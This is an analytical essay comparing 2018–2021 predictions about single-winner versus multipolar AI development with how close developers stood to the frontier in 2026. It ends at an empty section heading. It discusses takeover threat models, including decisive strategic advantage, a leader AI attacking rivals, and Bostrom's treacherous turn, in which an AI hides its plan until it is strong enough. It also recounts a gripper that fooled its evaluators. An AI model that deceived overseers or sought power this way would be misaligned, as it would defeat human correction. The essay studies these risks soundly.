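# Predictions of many AI developers, 2018 to 2021, compared with the frontier in 2026

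## The single dominant AI in the classic argument for AI risk

In multipolar AI development, several companies or states hold AI systems of roughly equal ability, so none of them can overrule the rest. In unipolar development, one actor or system is far ahead of all the others. Through the 2000s and much of the 2010s, people who wrote about AI as a danger to human survival mostly had the unipolar case in mind. Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers revisited those writings and came to expect more gradual progress, with many developers and no sudden winner. Even if the AI industry had taken that shape by 2026, it could still be just as dangerous as one with a single dominant developer.

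Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gave the fullest version of the older argument in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines superintelligence as an intellect that greatly outperforms humans in nearly every field that matters. He argues that an ordinary technological lead could end in humans permanently losing control.

### From a lead to world domination

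The initial lead can be small. Katja Grace reports in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group, that the front-runner in the historical technology races Bostrom examined was between a few months and a few years ahead of the next project. A lead of that size usually brings little more than some market share.

Self-improvement is supposed to change this. Once an AI system does AI research about as well as its makers, it can work on a successor that does the research better still, and the process can repeat. Bostrom calls the climb from roughly human ability to far beyond it the takeoff. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on AI theory, had earlier given the mathematical intuition in *Hard Takeoff* (2008). With constant outside effort, ability y grows in a straight line over time t, so y = mt. If the system's own ability drives the improvement, the rate of growth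 depends on y, so dy/dt = my, and ability grows like compound interest, y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that a real chain of such loops would either fizzle out, as improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or run away. Growth at a pace people could follow would need returns that diminish at exactly the right rate. A reader correctly objected under the post that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't separate slow growth from fast. It gives the shape of the curve, but the speed, on which nearly everything else in the argument depends, has to be worked out some other way.

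The faster AI improves, the larger the gap in ability that a given delay produces. If a follower is six months behind the leader on the same curve and ability doubles once a year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable. If ability doubles every month, the ratio is 64, and if it doubles every week, the ratio is about 67 million. It is unclear what "twice as capable" would mean, but faster doubling clearly widens the gap. This is why Bostrom thinks a second project could already be in its own takeoff when the leader completes its takeoff, and still end up hopelessly behind.

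Bostrom calls a large enough gap a decisive strategic advantage, which Grace paraphrases as "a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination". A fast takeoff is the most likely way to get one, but other factors matter too. Ideas leak from one project to another, and governments may regulate the leader or seize its gains. Disloyal lieutenants can weaken a human conspiracy, but an AI project might avoid this problem if its builders can make the system more loyal.

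How long a lead has to be depends on what the follower can do with the time. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers, wrote this down as a simple model with two power-seeking AI systems. The leader needs some time to prepare an attack that would permanently disempower its rival (AT), the follower needs some time to prepare a defence (DT), and the follower starts its takeoff later by a lag (LT). The leader ends up alone if

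AT < LT + DT.

Suppose an attack takes 30 days to prepare and a defence takes 10. A follower that lags the leader by 15 days is ready on day 25 and survives, but one that lags by 60 days cannot be ready in time. In one of the paper's examples, the lag is months while attack and defence take days, and the modelled probability of a single survivor is 92 percent or more. Of that figure, 91 percentage points come directly from the assumed probability that the lag exceeds the attack time. The model also leaves out bargaining and assumes the leader attacks as soon as it can. It is therefore more useful for showing which quantities matter than for forecasting.

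In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom had introduced the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that can fend off any threat to its own supremacy. A world government or an AI could be a singleton. Bostrom argues that a superintelligence with a decisive advantage would be more likely than a human group to use it to become a singleton. As an illustration, a commenter on Grace's post suggested that a country would probably decline a gamble with even odds of world hegemony and destruction, but an AI without the human aversion to risk might take it.

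After that, the outcome depends on the goals of one system. Bostrom argues that intelligence and final goals vary independently (the orthogonality thesis), so a very capable system could have almost any goal. He also argues that systems with quite different goals have reason to acquire the same means, above all resources (the instrumental convergence thesis). The failure he has in mind is generally called misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims, or uses means, that its developers did not intend. In one of his examples, the system's goal is to please its sponsor, and the most effective way to do so is to turn the sponsor into a grinning idiot. Every attempt to stop the system fails if it already has a decisive strategic advantage. Otherwise, it may hide its plan until it is strong enough to carry it out, which Bostrom calls a treacherous turn.

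A single fault in the dominant system is therefore enough to cause a catastrophe for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein observe that in a unipolar world, the chance of a safe outcome is roughly the chance that the dominant system is aligned. If that chance is one in ten, humanity gets only one attempt, with roughly a one in ten chance of success.

### The quarrel over sudden growth

Even in 2014, few people believed that a single project would get to dictate the future. Grace noticed that the doubters often disagreed with Bostrom early in the argument, over the claim that one project could plausibly overtake the whole world in less than a month. Her post includes such a dissent by Paul Christiano, who works on AI alignment. Christiano argued that new technologies usually spread because an inventor gains more by selling them than by hoarding them, and because a small group does research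 more slowly than everyone else combined. To outcompete the world, a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold rise in productivity.

Ten thousand times a billion dollars is $10 trillion, and the world economy was then about $80 trillion. Christiano added that a thousandfold rise would leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. But a larger project needs a smaller multiple, so a developer that spends $100 billion would need only a hundredfold rise to reach $10 trillion. Christiano also allowed for a sudden change in which resources matter. If AI research quickly went from a small part of the economy to most of it, a company with 0.01 percent of the world's resources could end up with 90 percent.

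The same disagreement had already filled weeks of blog posts in late 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* ("foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement). Yudkowsky expected the growth to be local. He thought a small team would find a few deep insights, and its system would begin to rewrite its own code and leave everyone else behind. His precedents were the origin of life and the arrival of human intelligence. Robin Hanson, an economist, reasoned from farming and industry. Both made the world economy grow far faster, yet the places where they began gained only a modest advantage, because outsiders copied them and the pioneers needed trading partners. Hanson's favourite test case was Douglas Engelbart, whose team set out in the 1960s to build computer tools that would help it build better tools. The team demonstrated the mouse,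 hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but lost most of its funding a few years later. Hanson concluded that good tools take thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1 percent, and guessed that Yudkowsky put it at over 10 percent.

Toward the end, Hanson described the scenario as roughly sixty doublings of capability within about a week. Yudkowsky rejected that reading and said his argument would still hold if the runaway phase took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but not unheard-of. By this point secrecy mattered to the dispute about as much as speed, because even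 a fast-growing leader loses its advantage if everyone else can copy what it learns.

Bostrom did not treat a single winner as certain. The eleventh of the book's fifteen chapters covers what he calls multipolar scenarios, in which no single agent takes over. Predicting anything about them requires knowing how the agents would interact as well as each one's goals. He thought these scenarios would bring different troubles rather than safety. If machines can cheaply replace human workers and there is little regulation, wages fall to about the cost of the machines, which may be less than a person needs to live on, and the owners of capital collect all the income. If newly created people or digital minds can draw on a common pool of resources, their numbers probably grow until the resources run short.

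### The researchers who reopened the question

Four researchers represent the reappraisal of 2018 to 2021 here, and this section calls them and others who argued along similar lines the reappraisers. Ben Garfinkel, a research fellow at Bostrom's institute, criticised the classic arguments premise by premise. His main doubt was that a single system would make massive jumps in capability. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, led the institute's work on AI governance. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early writing on nanotechnology, also worked there and pictured advanced AI as a large collection of specialised services. Christiano, who was at OpenAI for most of those years, developed the doubts he had voiced in 2014 into an account of how AI could go wrong without a sudden takeover.

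All of them were close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and careers do the most good, which gave the exercise some urgency. By the time Lempel, Wiblin and Harris (2020) published *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, a long podcast interview, the case for working on AI risk had influenced millions of dollars in funding and many people's careers. Yet apart from Bostrom's book and Yudkowsky's essays, very little had been written on how an AI accident could end in catastrophe, and few sceptics had examined the case point by point. Garfinkel still favoured expanding AI safety as a field, but he thought the published arguments were not strong enough to justify how heavily people relied on them.

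### Developers, models and copies

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky saw two feasible routes to machine intelligence: writing programs by hand and simulating human brains. Developers instead train the leading systems of 2026, which means that a computer adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's parameters or weights, until the outputs are good. Training a model and running it for millions of users both take a great deal of computing power. People in the field call this compute and often count it in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chip. The frontier is the level of the most capable models available to the public at a given date, although a developer may have something stronger in-house. Most frontier developers keep the weights to themselves and sell access, but anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, modify them and run them on their own machines.

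All this makes it harder to say how many AIs there are. In Bostrom's central scenario, one project builds one system, and any copies that system makes of itself serve the same goals, so it hardly matters whether one counts developers, distinct models or running copies. Outside that scenario, the three counts can differ enormously. A single developer's open-weight model may run on the machines of thousands of unconnected organisations. Or five companies might have equally good models while one of them owns four fifths of the chips. That world is multipolar if one counts developers or models. But chips limit how many copies can run at once, so if the copies do the research and the hacking, the company with the most chips has four times the labour of its rivals combined.

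Grace pointed out in 2014 that the copies of one AI could together outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because they might work for different parties. A company could sell versions of its system to many organisations, each adapted to the buyer's goals, and she thought that technologies usually spread widely. Power stays spread out only while the copies actually serve their buyers. All the copies may share a fault from the original training, and customers who rely on the same model have no independent system to turn to.

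## What was predicted between 2018 and 2021

The four reappraisers argued mainly about how fast AI would advance, and whether one system would leap ahead or many would improve gradually. None of them set out to forecast how many organisations would be building advanced AI. Their expectations about that number came from the main argument, and they often gave them only a sentence or two. Other people later stated these expectations more firmly than the reappraisers had.

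### Garfinkel's doubts about a sudden jump

Most published disaster stories rely on a sudden leap by a single system. Garfinkel (2018) said in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, a talk at an effective altruism conference in London, that it was "really not clear" that anyone should expect such a jump, and referred the audience to Grace and Christiano for the detailed reasons. He doubted other people's evidence but didn't say what would happen instead, and he warned the audience that he was not a technical researcher.

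Garfinkel described an alternative to the classic picture of AI development in the interview with Lempel and colleagues, which came out in July 2020 but was first recorded about nine months earlier. He called the classic picture the "brain in a box", a phrase he took from Yudkowsky. In that picture, AI changes rather little for years, and then, within perhaps a day or a month, someone has a system with roughly human abilities. In the picture he found more plausible, AI systems take over more human tasks every year, and individual systems gradually become more general. By the time one of them can do everything a person can do, others have long outperformed people at most tasks.

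When asked for a probability, Garfinkel gave less than a 10 percent chance of a very large jump, which he called a "somewhat made up number". His benchmark for "very large", borrowed from Christiano, was a sudden leap from normal economic growth of about 3 percent a year to a year of 50 percent or more. He thought there was at least a one in three chance that the world would eventually change at a radically faster pace, but if it did, less than a 5 percent chance that the transition would take only about two years.

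Lempel suggested that the jump might come later, once one system contributes more to AI research than all the others together. Garfinkel agreed that such a system might well extend its lead, but argued that an earlier jump must have put it that far ahead. Anyone who relies on a dominant system's feedback loop must therefore explain separately how it became dominant. This is a good reply to the idea of a sudden jump in a system's ability. It is weaker against the possibility that a company comes to do most of the world's AI research by buying up most of the chips over several years, since that requires no jump.

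Soon after the interview appeared, Garfinkel wrote in reply to readers' questions on the Effective Altruism Forum that the smoother progress is, the harder it becomes to tell a story in which one group gets far ahead of the others. He added that he was unsure how uneven progress would have to be for one group to get that far ahead. This is about as close as he came to predicting a multipolar world.

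### Christiano's slow takeoff, which is fast

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough inside a small group with a continuous acceleration distributed more widely. He expected the second, which he called slow takeoff. By his test, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

"Slow" is misleading here. At 3 percent growth, the world economy takes more than 23 years to double. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19 percent a year, six times as much. AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, compares Christiano's test with the terms in *Superintelligence*, where a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. The scales don't match exactly, because Bostrom was timing the rise of AI and Christiano the growth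 of the economy, but much of what Christiano calls slow would be moderate for Bostrom.

Christiano reasoned that merely very powerful AI will come before incredibly powerful AI. If a future system can double world output in a year, an earlier, weaker one should already have produced growth of perhaps 50 percent, and he thought the gap between the two would probably be years rather than months or decades. On this view, AI transforms the world sooner than in the classic story, because much happens before anyone has a superintelligence. Yudkowsky, commenting on the text in late 2021, called this framing disingenuous. According to the blog post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

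The doubling test is probably the most precise forecast of the period, but it doesn't measure how many developers there are. World output could double in four years because one company sells its system to everybody. The test is also a poor early warning, since nobody can score it until growth is faster than ever before, and AI could do irreversible damage before its effects show up in the growth figures.

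### The historical case against jumps

AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* approached the same dispute through the history of technology. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities.) AI Impacts measured a jump by how many years of progress at the previous rate it equaled. Chess programs, for instance, made a jump of a bit over five years in 2007. Jumps of more than about ten years seemed rare for any measure people cared about, and the group had verified around five of them.

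AI Impacts also went through the reasons people had given for thinking AGI might still be an exception. One is that humans achieve vastly more than apes although little evolutionary time separates them. But evolution was not selecting for moon landings or physics, and much of the human advantage may come from language and shared knowledge, which would make it a fact about groups more than about individual brains. Another reason is that intelligence may rest on one simple insight that somebody will suddenly find. AI Impacts replied that people have found many simple things before, and large jumps remained rare. A third is that software is easy to copy, so the first AGI could soon be running on a huge number of machines. A new audio player can also spread quickly, but it replaces one that was only slightly worse, so quality doesn't jump much.

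AI Impacts found none of the arguments convincing but still called the question open. It also thought that one party would "arguably" need a large discontinuity to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It conceded that a feedback loop in which AI improves AI is not strictly a discontinuity, because each step is only a little faster than the last. It set the idea aside because feedback loops are common and rarely run fast and far enough to dominate the world. Yet if progress is steep enough, a developer only a short time behind would be far behind in capability, so a decisive advantage might not require a discontinuity. The history of technology is decent evidence against discontinuities but much weaker evidence against such a steep feedback loop.

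### Many systems, possibly few owners

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a collection of services and focuses more on how they would work than on speed. A translation service, for example, takes in one text and returns another. It may need enormous knowledge of the world to translate well, but it doesn't need plans for the world's future. Developing new services is itself a service, made up of many separate tasks such as designing, training and testing, which researchers can automate one at a time. AI can then speed up its own development without any single system rewriting itself.

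From this Drexler concluded that the capacity for AI research would be spread widely, and that any advanced system would exist alongside diverse systems of similar ability. He saw substantial reason to think that affordable, widely available hardware could already run superintelligent-level AI, given the right software. These claims concerned the structure of the technology, and he was more cautious about who would own it. He wrote that his model is compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities strongly. He also accepted that AI could provide decisive strategic advantages. One company might run the whole collection of services, which would look to the rest of the world much like Bostrom's single project.

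In a 2020 essay on AI governance, Dafoe described a "diverse, global, ecology of AI systems" alongside the view centred on one or a few superintelligent agents. Some of these systems might resemble agents, and others might be more like services or corporations. He also described a perspective, common among economists, in which AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity and matters through the many ordinary ways people use it.

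Dafoe didn't rank the essay's perspectives by likelihood, though people sometimes read it as a forecast that the ecology will win out. He said that the perspectives are not mutually exclusive, that superintelligence is sufficient but not necessary for an existential risk, and that great uncertainty called for work on all the perspectives. He also mentioned that AI could make global markets more oligopolistic, with a few large firms dominating them. That outcome lies between a single winner and many competitors, and by 2020 it was perhaps the more natural guess for an industry with very large fixed costs.

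### The strong version, in paraphrase

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) contains the boldest statement of the multipolar view, though Kokotajlo himself disagreed with it. He was paraphrasing what he had heard people say on several occasions. By his account, they believed that sudden jumps in technology are very rare and that one project is very unlikely to produce more innovations than the rest of the world combined. They expected progress to resemble the Industrial Revolution, with continuous growth across many projects and factions that trade with one another and steal one another's technology. They thought no project or AI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because others would always be only slightly less powerful and coalitions would form against the front-runner.

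Kokotajlo noted that people who held this view often cited Christiano in support. He reported hearing a shorter claim from Christiano himself, that the future will be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster. Kokotajlo argued that even if this were true, there was at least a 30 percent chance that one project could gain a decisive advantage.

The paraphrase is useful because it combines claims that the reappraisers mostly made separately and with more hedging. Garfinkel doubted the jump, Drexler expected research capacity to spread, and Christiano expected continuous acceleration. None of the three went as far as the confident conclusion that no one *can* get decisively ahead, which is hard to reconcile with Drexler's allowance for strong centralisation and Christiano's one-in-three estimate.

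No one in this group seems to have predicted how many developers there would be. Garfinkel spoke of "lots of" systems and the paraphrase has "many projects and factions", which could mean a handful or hundreds. They also said little about who would compete. Garfinkel's talk describes countries competing for the economic and military benefits of AI, and Dafoe's essay discusses rivalry between great powers, but neither singles out Chinese developers. Open-weight models hardly come up. The closest ideas are stolen technology and Drexler's cheap hardware, but neither involves a company giving away its best model. The timing explains some of this. Drexler's report came out in January 2019, a month before OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model.

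### What gradual progress was supposed to buy

The reappraisers expected a gradual path to be safer in some respects, and Garfinkel gave the fullest account in the Lempel interview. He argued that people can extrapolate a trend, so change is less likely to surprise them and they have time to build institutions. He admitted that foresight does not guarantee success, as with climate change, but he thought the world was still much better off for having seen that problem coming.

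A prediction more important for misalignment was that small failures should come before large ones. Garfinkel reasoned that if AI systems fill the economy for years before any of them can do serious harm, people should notice such problems early. He already had a mild example, a simulated robotic gripper that was trained to handle an object but learned to place itself between the object and the camera so that it only appeared to touch the object. Drexler also expected developers to gain broad experience with AI behaviour that was problematic but not catastrophic.

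Lempel raised the standard objection, Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which people would have no early failures to notice. Garfinkel replied that if training methods tend to produce deceptive systems, they should first produce some that are bad at deceiving. This reply is plausible as long as ability grows slowly relative to the time people need to catch and understand a failure. It is weaker if systems quickly progress from clumsy to competent deception, or if developers fix the visible behaviour but not its cause.

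Early failures also give developers time to try a safety method on a simple system, find out where it breaks as systems improve, and adjust it. In his forum answers, Garfinkel gave the example of a cleaning robot whose only goal is to minimise dust. Its designers would see their mistake long before the robot learned how to take over the world, and probably before it could operate a door knob. The last expected benefit, which Garfinkel credited to Drexler, is that AI systems built along the way could help people design and monitor later ones, so people facing advanced AI would not have only the tools available at the time of the forum answers. Drexler went further and suggested that a well-prepared world could use AI-based security services to contain superintelligent agents that nobody trusted.

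All of these benefits come from gradual progress, and none strictly requires more than one developer. A single developer whose systems improved slowly would also see small failures first, have time to experiment, and have earlier models to help with later ones. Competitors might add other benefits, for instance by exposing each other's mistakes, but that claim needs a separate argument.

Garfinkel didn't make that argument, and on misalignment he came close to rejecting it. He wrote in the forum answers that if the world held several very capable systems and most were badly misaligned, he would not count on them to balance each other out, any more than endangered gorillas should count on warring human communities to do so. He didn't regard decentralised power as "a really major benefit in its own right" against misalignment, because most of the systems would still have to be safe. He put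 the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the next century at between 0.1 and 1 percent, well below the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of one in ten for unaligned AI. His optimism rested on gradual learning and on his view that developers shape a system's goals and abilities together, and it had little to do with the number of rivals.

### What it was supposed to cost

The reappraisers did not expect a world of gradual AI progress to be calm. In the 2018 talk, Garfinkel listed ways in which competition between countries over AI could raise the risk of war. The balance of power might shift, new weapons might favour attack or make accidental escalation more likely, and governments might misread one another while the technology was changing quickly. But he cautioned that hardly anyone had studied whether AI would be destabilising, and that even a mid-sized war might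 not alter the very long-run future, which was what his audience mostly cared about.

In 2020 Garfinkel told one reader that the more gradual AI progress is, the more important instability and "bad attractor states" become relative to failures of safety and alignment. A bad attractor state is a bad condition that pressures push the world towards, whether or not anyone wants it. He used early farming as an example. Some evidence suggests that people often preferred to live as hunter-gatherers, but farming gave the groups that adopted it an advantage, and the others had to follow or lose influence. Garfinkel thought such problems might also be harder to solve than technical ones. Enough research would probably fix a technical fault, but escaping a bad attractor state might take international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and there may be no way to build them.

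Dafoe called this kind of harm structural risk. He observed that most discussion of AI danger concerns either deliberate misuse or accidents that someone could have taken more care to avoid. The combustion engine contributed to urban sprawl, strategic bombers and climate change, but it is hard to blame any of these on one negligent or malicious person. He expected AI to bring comparable effects through nuclear instability, inequality, surveillance and races in which developers skimp on safety. More generally, he argued that intense competition pushes people to give up human values that conflict with competitive success.

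Drexler also warned that automated research could bring familiar problems, such as system failures, criminal abuse and economic disruption, sooner than people expected and perhaps in a more acute form. He thought extreme risks might be relatively avoidable but could also arise more quickly.

### What the field believed in August 2020

In August 2020 Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed a wider group than the four influential reappraisers. They wrote to 135 researchers, most of them at leading AI safety and governance organisations, and 75 replied. Respondents assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and divided the probability among five scenarios and an "other" option, to show how they thought it would have happened. The survey did not measure how likely they thought such a catastrophe was.

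In the first scenario, Bostrom's, a single hostile AI takes over. Two more came from Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like*. In one, AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people care about. In the other, many AI systems are accidentally trained to seek influence and eventually seize it. The remaining two were deliberate misuse of AI and a war between humans that AI made possible or worse.

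The median probabilities for the five scenarios all fell between 10 and 12.5 percent, and the median for "other" was 20 percent. (The published results give only this range, not a separate figure for each scenario.) The means were higher, at 15 to 18 percent for the five and 25 percent for "other". Individual respondents disagreed strongly, and for every scenario at least one gave 70 percent or more. For the single-AI takeover, the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20 percent. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, rating it at a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

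By 2020, even people who worked on AI risk saw a single dominant AI as one scenario among several. Sixty-nine percent of respondents said they gave it a lower probability than in their first year in the field, though they may have raised their estimates for other disasters rather than come to doubt a fast takeoff. The median respondent still gave a total of 50 percent to the three scenarios in which misaligned AI systems take some or all control of the future, and two of those three involve many systems.

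### Five claims to check

These texts are too hedged and too different from one another to score as a single forecast, but they yield five claims to compare with the world of 2026. The first three are about whether the world became multipolar, and the other two are about how that affected the risk.

1. Several developers stay near the frontier. This follows from the strong version, and more cautiously from Garfinkel's remark about smooth progress. Since nobody specified a number or a distance, the best available measure is each developer's lag, the time it takes to reach a level of capability that the frontier has already reached. Lags of a few months that stay stable would fit the claim, and a leader whose margin grows year after year would count against it.

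2. No developer out-innovates the rest of the world combined. Here the source is Kokotajlo's paraphrase, and Christiano had said something similar in 2014. Companies keep much of their research secret, so outsiders have to rely on indirect signs, such as how quickly rivals match a new capability and what share of the world's compute each company controls.

3. No system gains a decisive strategic advantage. The world of 2026 passes this test easily, and the pass means less than it seems to. In the classic argument the advantage comes only after AI does AI research about as well as its makers, so a quiet period before that point is what both sides predict.

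4. Failures show early and in mild forms. Garfinkel and Drexler both said so. Recorded incidents and laboratory tests can show whether misaligned behaviour turned up while it was still fairly harmless. They can't show that every serious fault will give such notice, and a warning is only useful if developers act on it.

5. Risk moves towards competition and structure. This is the hardest to judge, because Garfinkel's version is about relative importance. It could come true because misalignment turned out to be easier than people feared, or because rivalry became more dangerous while misalignment stayed as bad as ever. The categories also overlap. If a company releases a misaligned model because a competitor is a month ahead, the harm is both an accident and a product of the race.

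## How many developers are near the frontier

In early December 2026, Anthropic had the most capable model open to the public. OpenAI and Google were at most about a month behind, and another seven to ten developers were probably within a year. So the first of the five claims, that several developers stay near the frontier, looks right. But how near they seem depends heavily on the measure. In late October, the gap between the leading model and the best Chinese one went from 3 points to 12 within four days, although neither model had changed.

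### Points, percentages, preferences and months

The simplest measure of how far one developer is behind another is the difference between their scores on one benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that every model attempts. Its weakness is that no score can exceed 100 percent, so the difference can shrink even when the follower isn't catching up. Suppose a leader's odds of solving a task quadruple every six months, and a follower is always six months behind. In four tests, six months apart, the leader scores 50, 80, 94 and 98 percent, and the follower scores 20, 50, 80 and 94. The gap shrinks from 30 percentage points to 4.

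A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, averages nine benchmarks in version 5 of its Intelligence Index, giving equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. An average of percentages cannot exceed 100%, so the company keeps replacing easy tests with harder ones. In September 2026, it dropped GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, because the best models had little room left to improve on it.

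The scores change every time the tests are replaced. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (3 September 2026) lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 66 points and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 61. By 23 October, both had 53. That day, Willison's *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had reached 55, only 3 points below Claude Opus 5.5. After version 5 introduced harder tests, Kimi had 46 points and Opus had 58.

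The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), from the research group Epoch AI, avoids the ceiling because its ability scores have no upper limit. Epoch estimates an ability C for every model and a difficulty D for every benchmark so that the model's expected score on the benchmark is close to σ(a(C − D)). Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, and the parameter a describes how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. Epoch can then compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark, provided other models link them.

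The unit of Epoch's index is arbitrary, because Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, at 150. Percentage gaps between models on an index are therefore meaningless. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 8 percent below the leader on one of Artificial Analysis' indexes in December and 29 percent below on the other.

Another approach is to show people the work of two models, ask which they prefer, and calculate ratings from the wins and losses. On the usual chess scale, a model that is d points ahead should win a share 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) of the comparisons. In one of Artificial Analysis' tests, human graders judge interactive 3D scenes that models build. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra had 1318 points and Claude Fable 5.2 had 1271. If the test uses the usual scale, graders prefer GPT-6.2 Astra's scenes about 57 percent of the time. Such ratings can be close even when the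 models differ considerably in ability, because both may produce something people like when the request is easy.

Measuring the gap in months avoids arbitrary units. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates this lag from Artificial Analysis' Progress Index, a continuous scale meant for comparisons over time. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro had 337 points and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368. The first closed model with at least 337 points was Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 93 days earlier, on 1 September, so Kimi was about three months behind.

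The lag also depends on the end date used. Moonshot began selling access to Kimi on 23 October, 52 days after Fable 5.1 came out, and published the weights on 4 November, 64 days after. The lag then grows by one day each day until the developer releases something better, so a company that has just released a model looks closer to the frontier than one that is about to.

Small differences in score can also shift a lag by months. In April 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.1, which scored 149.94 on the ECI. This put it eight months behind GPT-5, which had scored 150.00. Two weeks later Alibaba released a preview of Qwen 3.6 Max, which scored 150.16. Because that is just above GPT-5's score, Qwen is compared with a model from autumn 2025 instead, and its lag is only five or six months. The margins of error on the GLM and Qwen scores are several points wide. *Updating the ECI methodology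 to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) describes a revision that estimates those margins better but can't make the underlying tests more precise.

Averages over many models are more reliable than comparisons of individual models. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Its earlier estimate was three months and about 7 points.

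The 8-point gap seems too large for the lag in months. Epoch AI also found that the frontier had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace 8 points would take almost seven months. The mismatch is probably partly because the frontier rises in jumps. The closed model that first passes a follower's score usually passes it by a point or two, which adds to the gap in points but not to the lag.

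### Why followers look closer on public tests

Anyone can read the questions in a public benchmark, so developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis by the people who run WeirdML, a private benchmark, tries to measure how much this matters. It covers nine public and eight private benchmarks. For most of them, it sets score thresholds five percentage points apart and counts the months between the first closed model to pass each threshold and the first open-weight model to do so. Open-weight models were four to six months behind on the public benchmarks and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

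Some of the difference may come from the testing. Testers who keep their questions private don't want to send them to a Chinese developer, so they run its models through other companies, which sometimes set the models up slightly wrong. OpenAI paid for the problems on one of the private maths tests and can see most of them, which may help its models. The analysis nevertheless speculates that the gap on real work is even larger, since the big closed labs have more business customers to learn from and less need to impress with benchmark scores.

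One good example is Ergo, an open-weight model that Amazon released on 1 December (Amazon, 2026). On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 77.9 and Ergo 74.2, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra at about 71 each. On tasks that Amazon took from its own businesses and kept out of training, Opus scored 85.3, GPT-6 Astra 80.8, Ergo 65.4 and Kimi 58.6. Amazon chose and ran these tests, but it had no reason to exaggerate how far its own model trailed. Kimi's score on the private tasks was between those of GPT-5.5, from April, and GPT-6 Astra, from September. By that standard, Kimi was between three and seven months behind.

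The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has also tested Chinese models. A reader of *How far behind are open models?* quoted its results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from April 2026, on a set of visual puzzles called ARC-AGI-2. V4 Pro solved 46 percent, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 63 percent and GPT-5.5 solved 79 percent. Opus 4.6 came out eleven weeks before V4 Pro, so the lag on this test was more than eleven weeks. The reader suggested lags of five months for some thresholds and eight or nine months for others, depending on which closed models had passed them first. The WeirdML team agreed in principle but pointed out that the government's settings differ from those used for the other published scores.

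Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark also goes out of date, because its makers design it to tell apart the models of their day. They divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each era, a leading lab jumps ahead and the others copy it. By their count, the time open-weight models take to match the closed model that started an era has halved with each new era.

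This finding and the WeirdML analysis, in which the gap was smallest around January 2025 and has grown since, seem to conflict because they measure different things. Cloutier and colleagues time how long followers take to match the first model of an era, and the leaders may have moved far ahead by then. Raschka's figures don't settle the trend either. Flagship open-weight models were 71 days behind at release in July 2024 (Meta's Llama 3.1), 130 days in January 2025 (DeepSeek-R1), 95 days in July 2026 (Kimi K3) and 64 days in November 2026 (Kimi K3.1 Pro). The gap did not widen steadily across these four models, but they are the successes, and the figures rest partly on public tests.

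All of these lags cover only levels of ability that followers have already reached, so they leave out whatever the leader can do that nobody has matched. Suppose a company released a model tomorrow that no rival could equal for five years. A month later, a rival that had been level with the company would be only one month behind by Raschka's method. The gap in points would show the leap at once, so it is useful to track both.

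Raschka notes that labs may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private. If Anthropic uses a model internally for two months before selling it, a follower's true lag is two months longer than it looks. Followers also hold models back, but perhaps for less time, since they have more to gain from releasing them quickly.

### Where each developer stood

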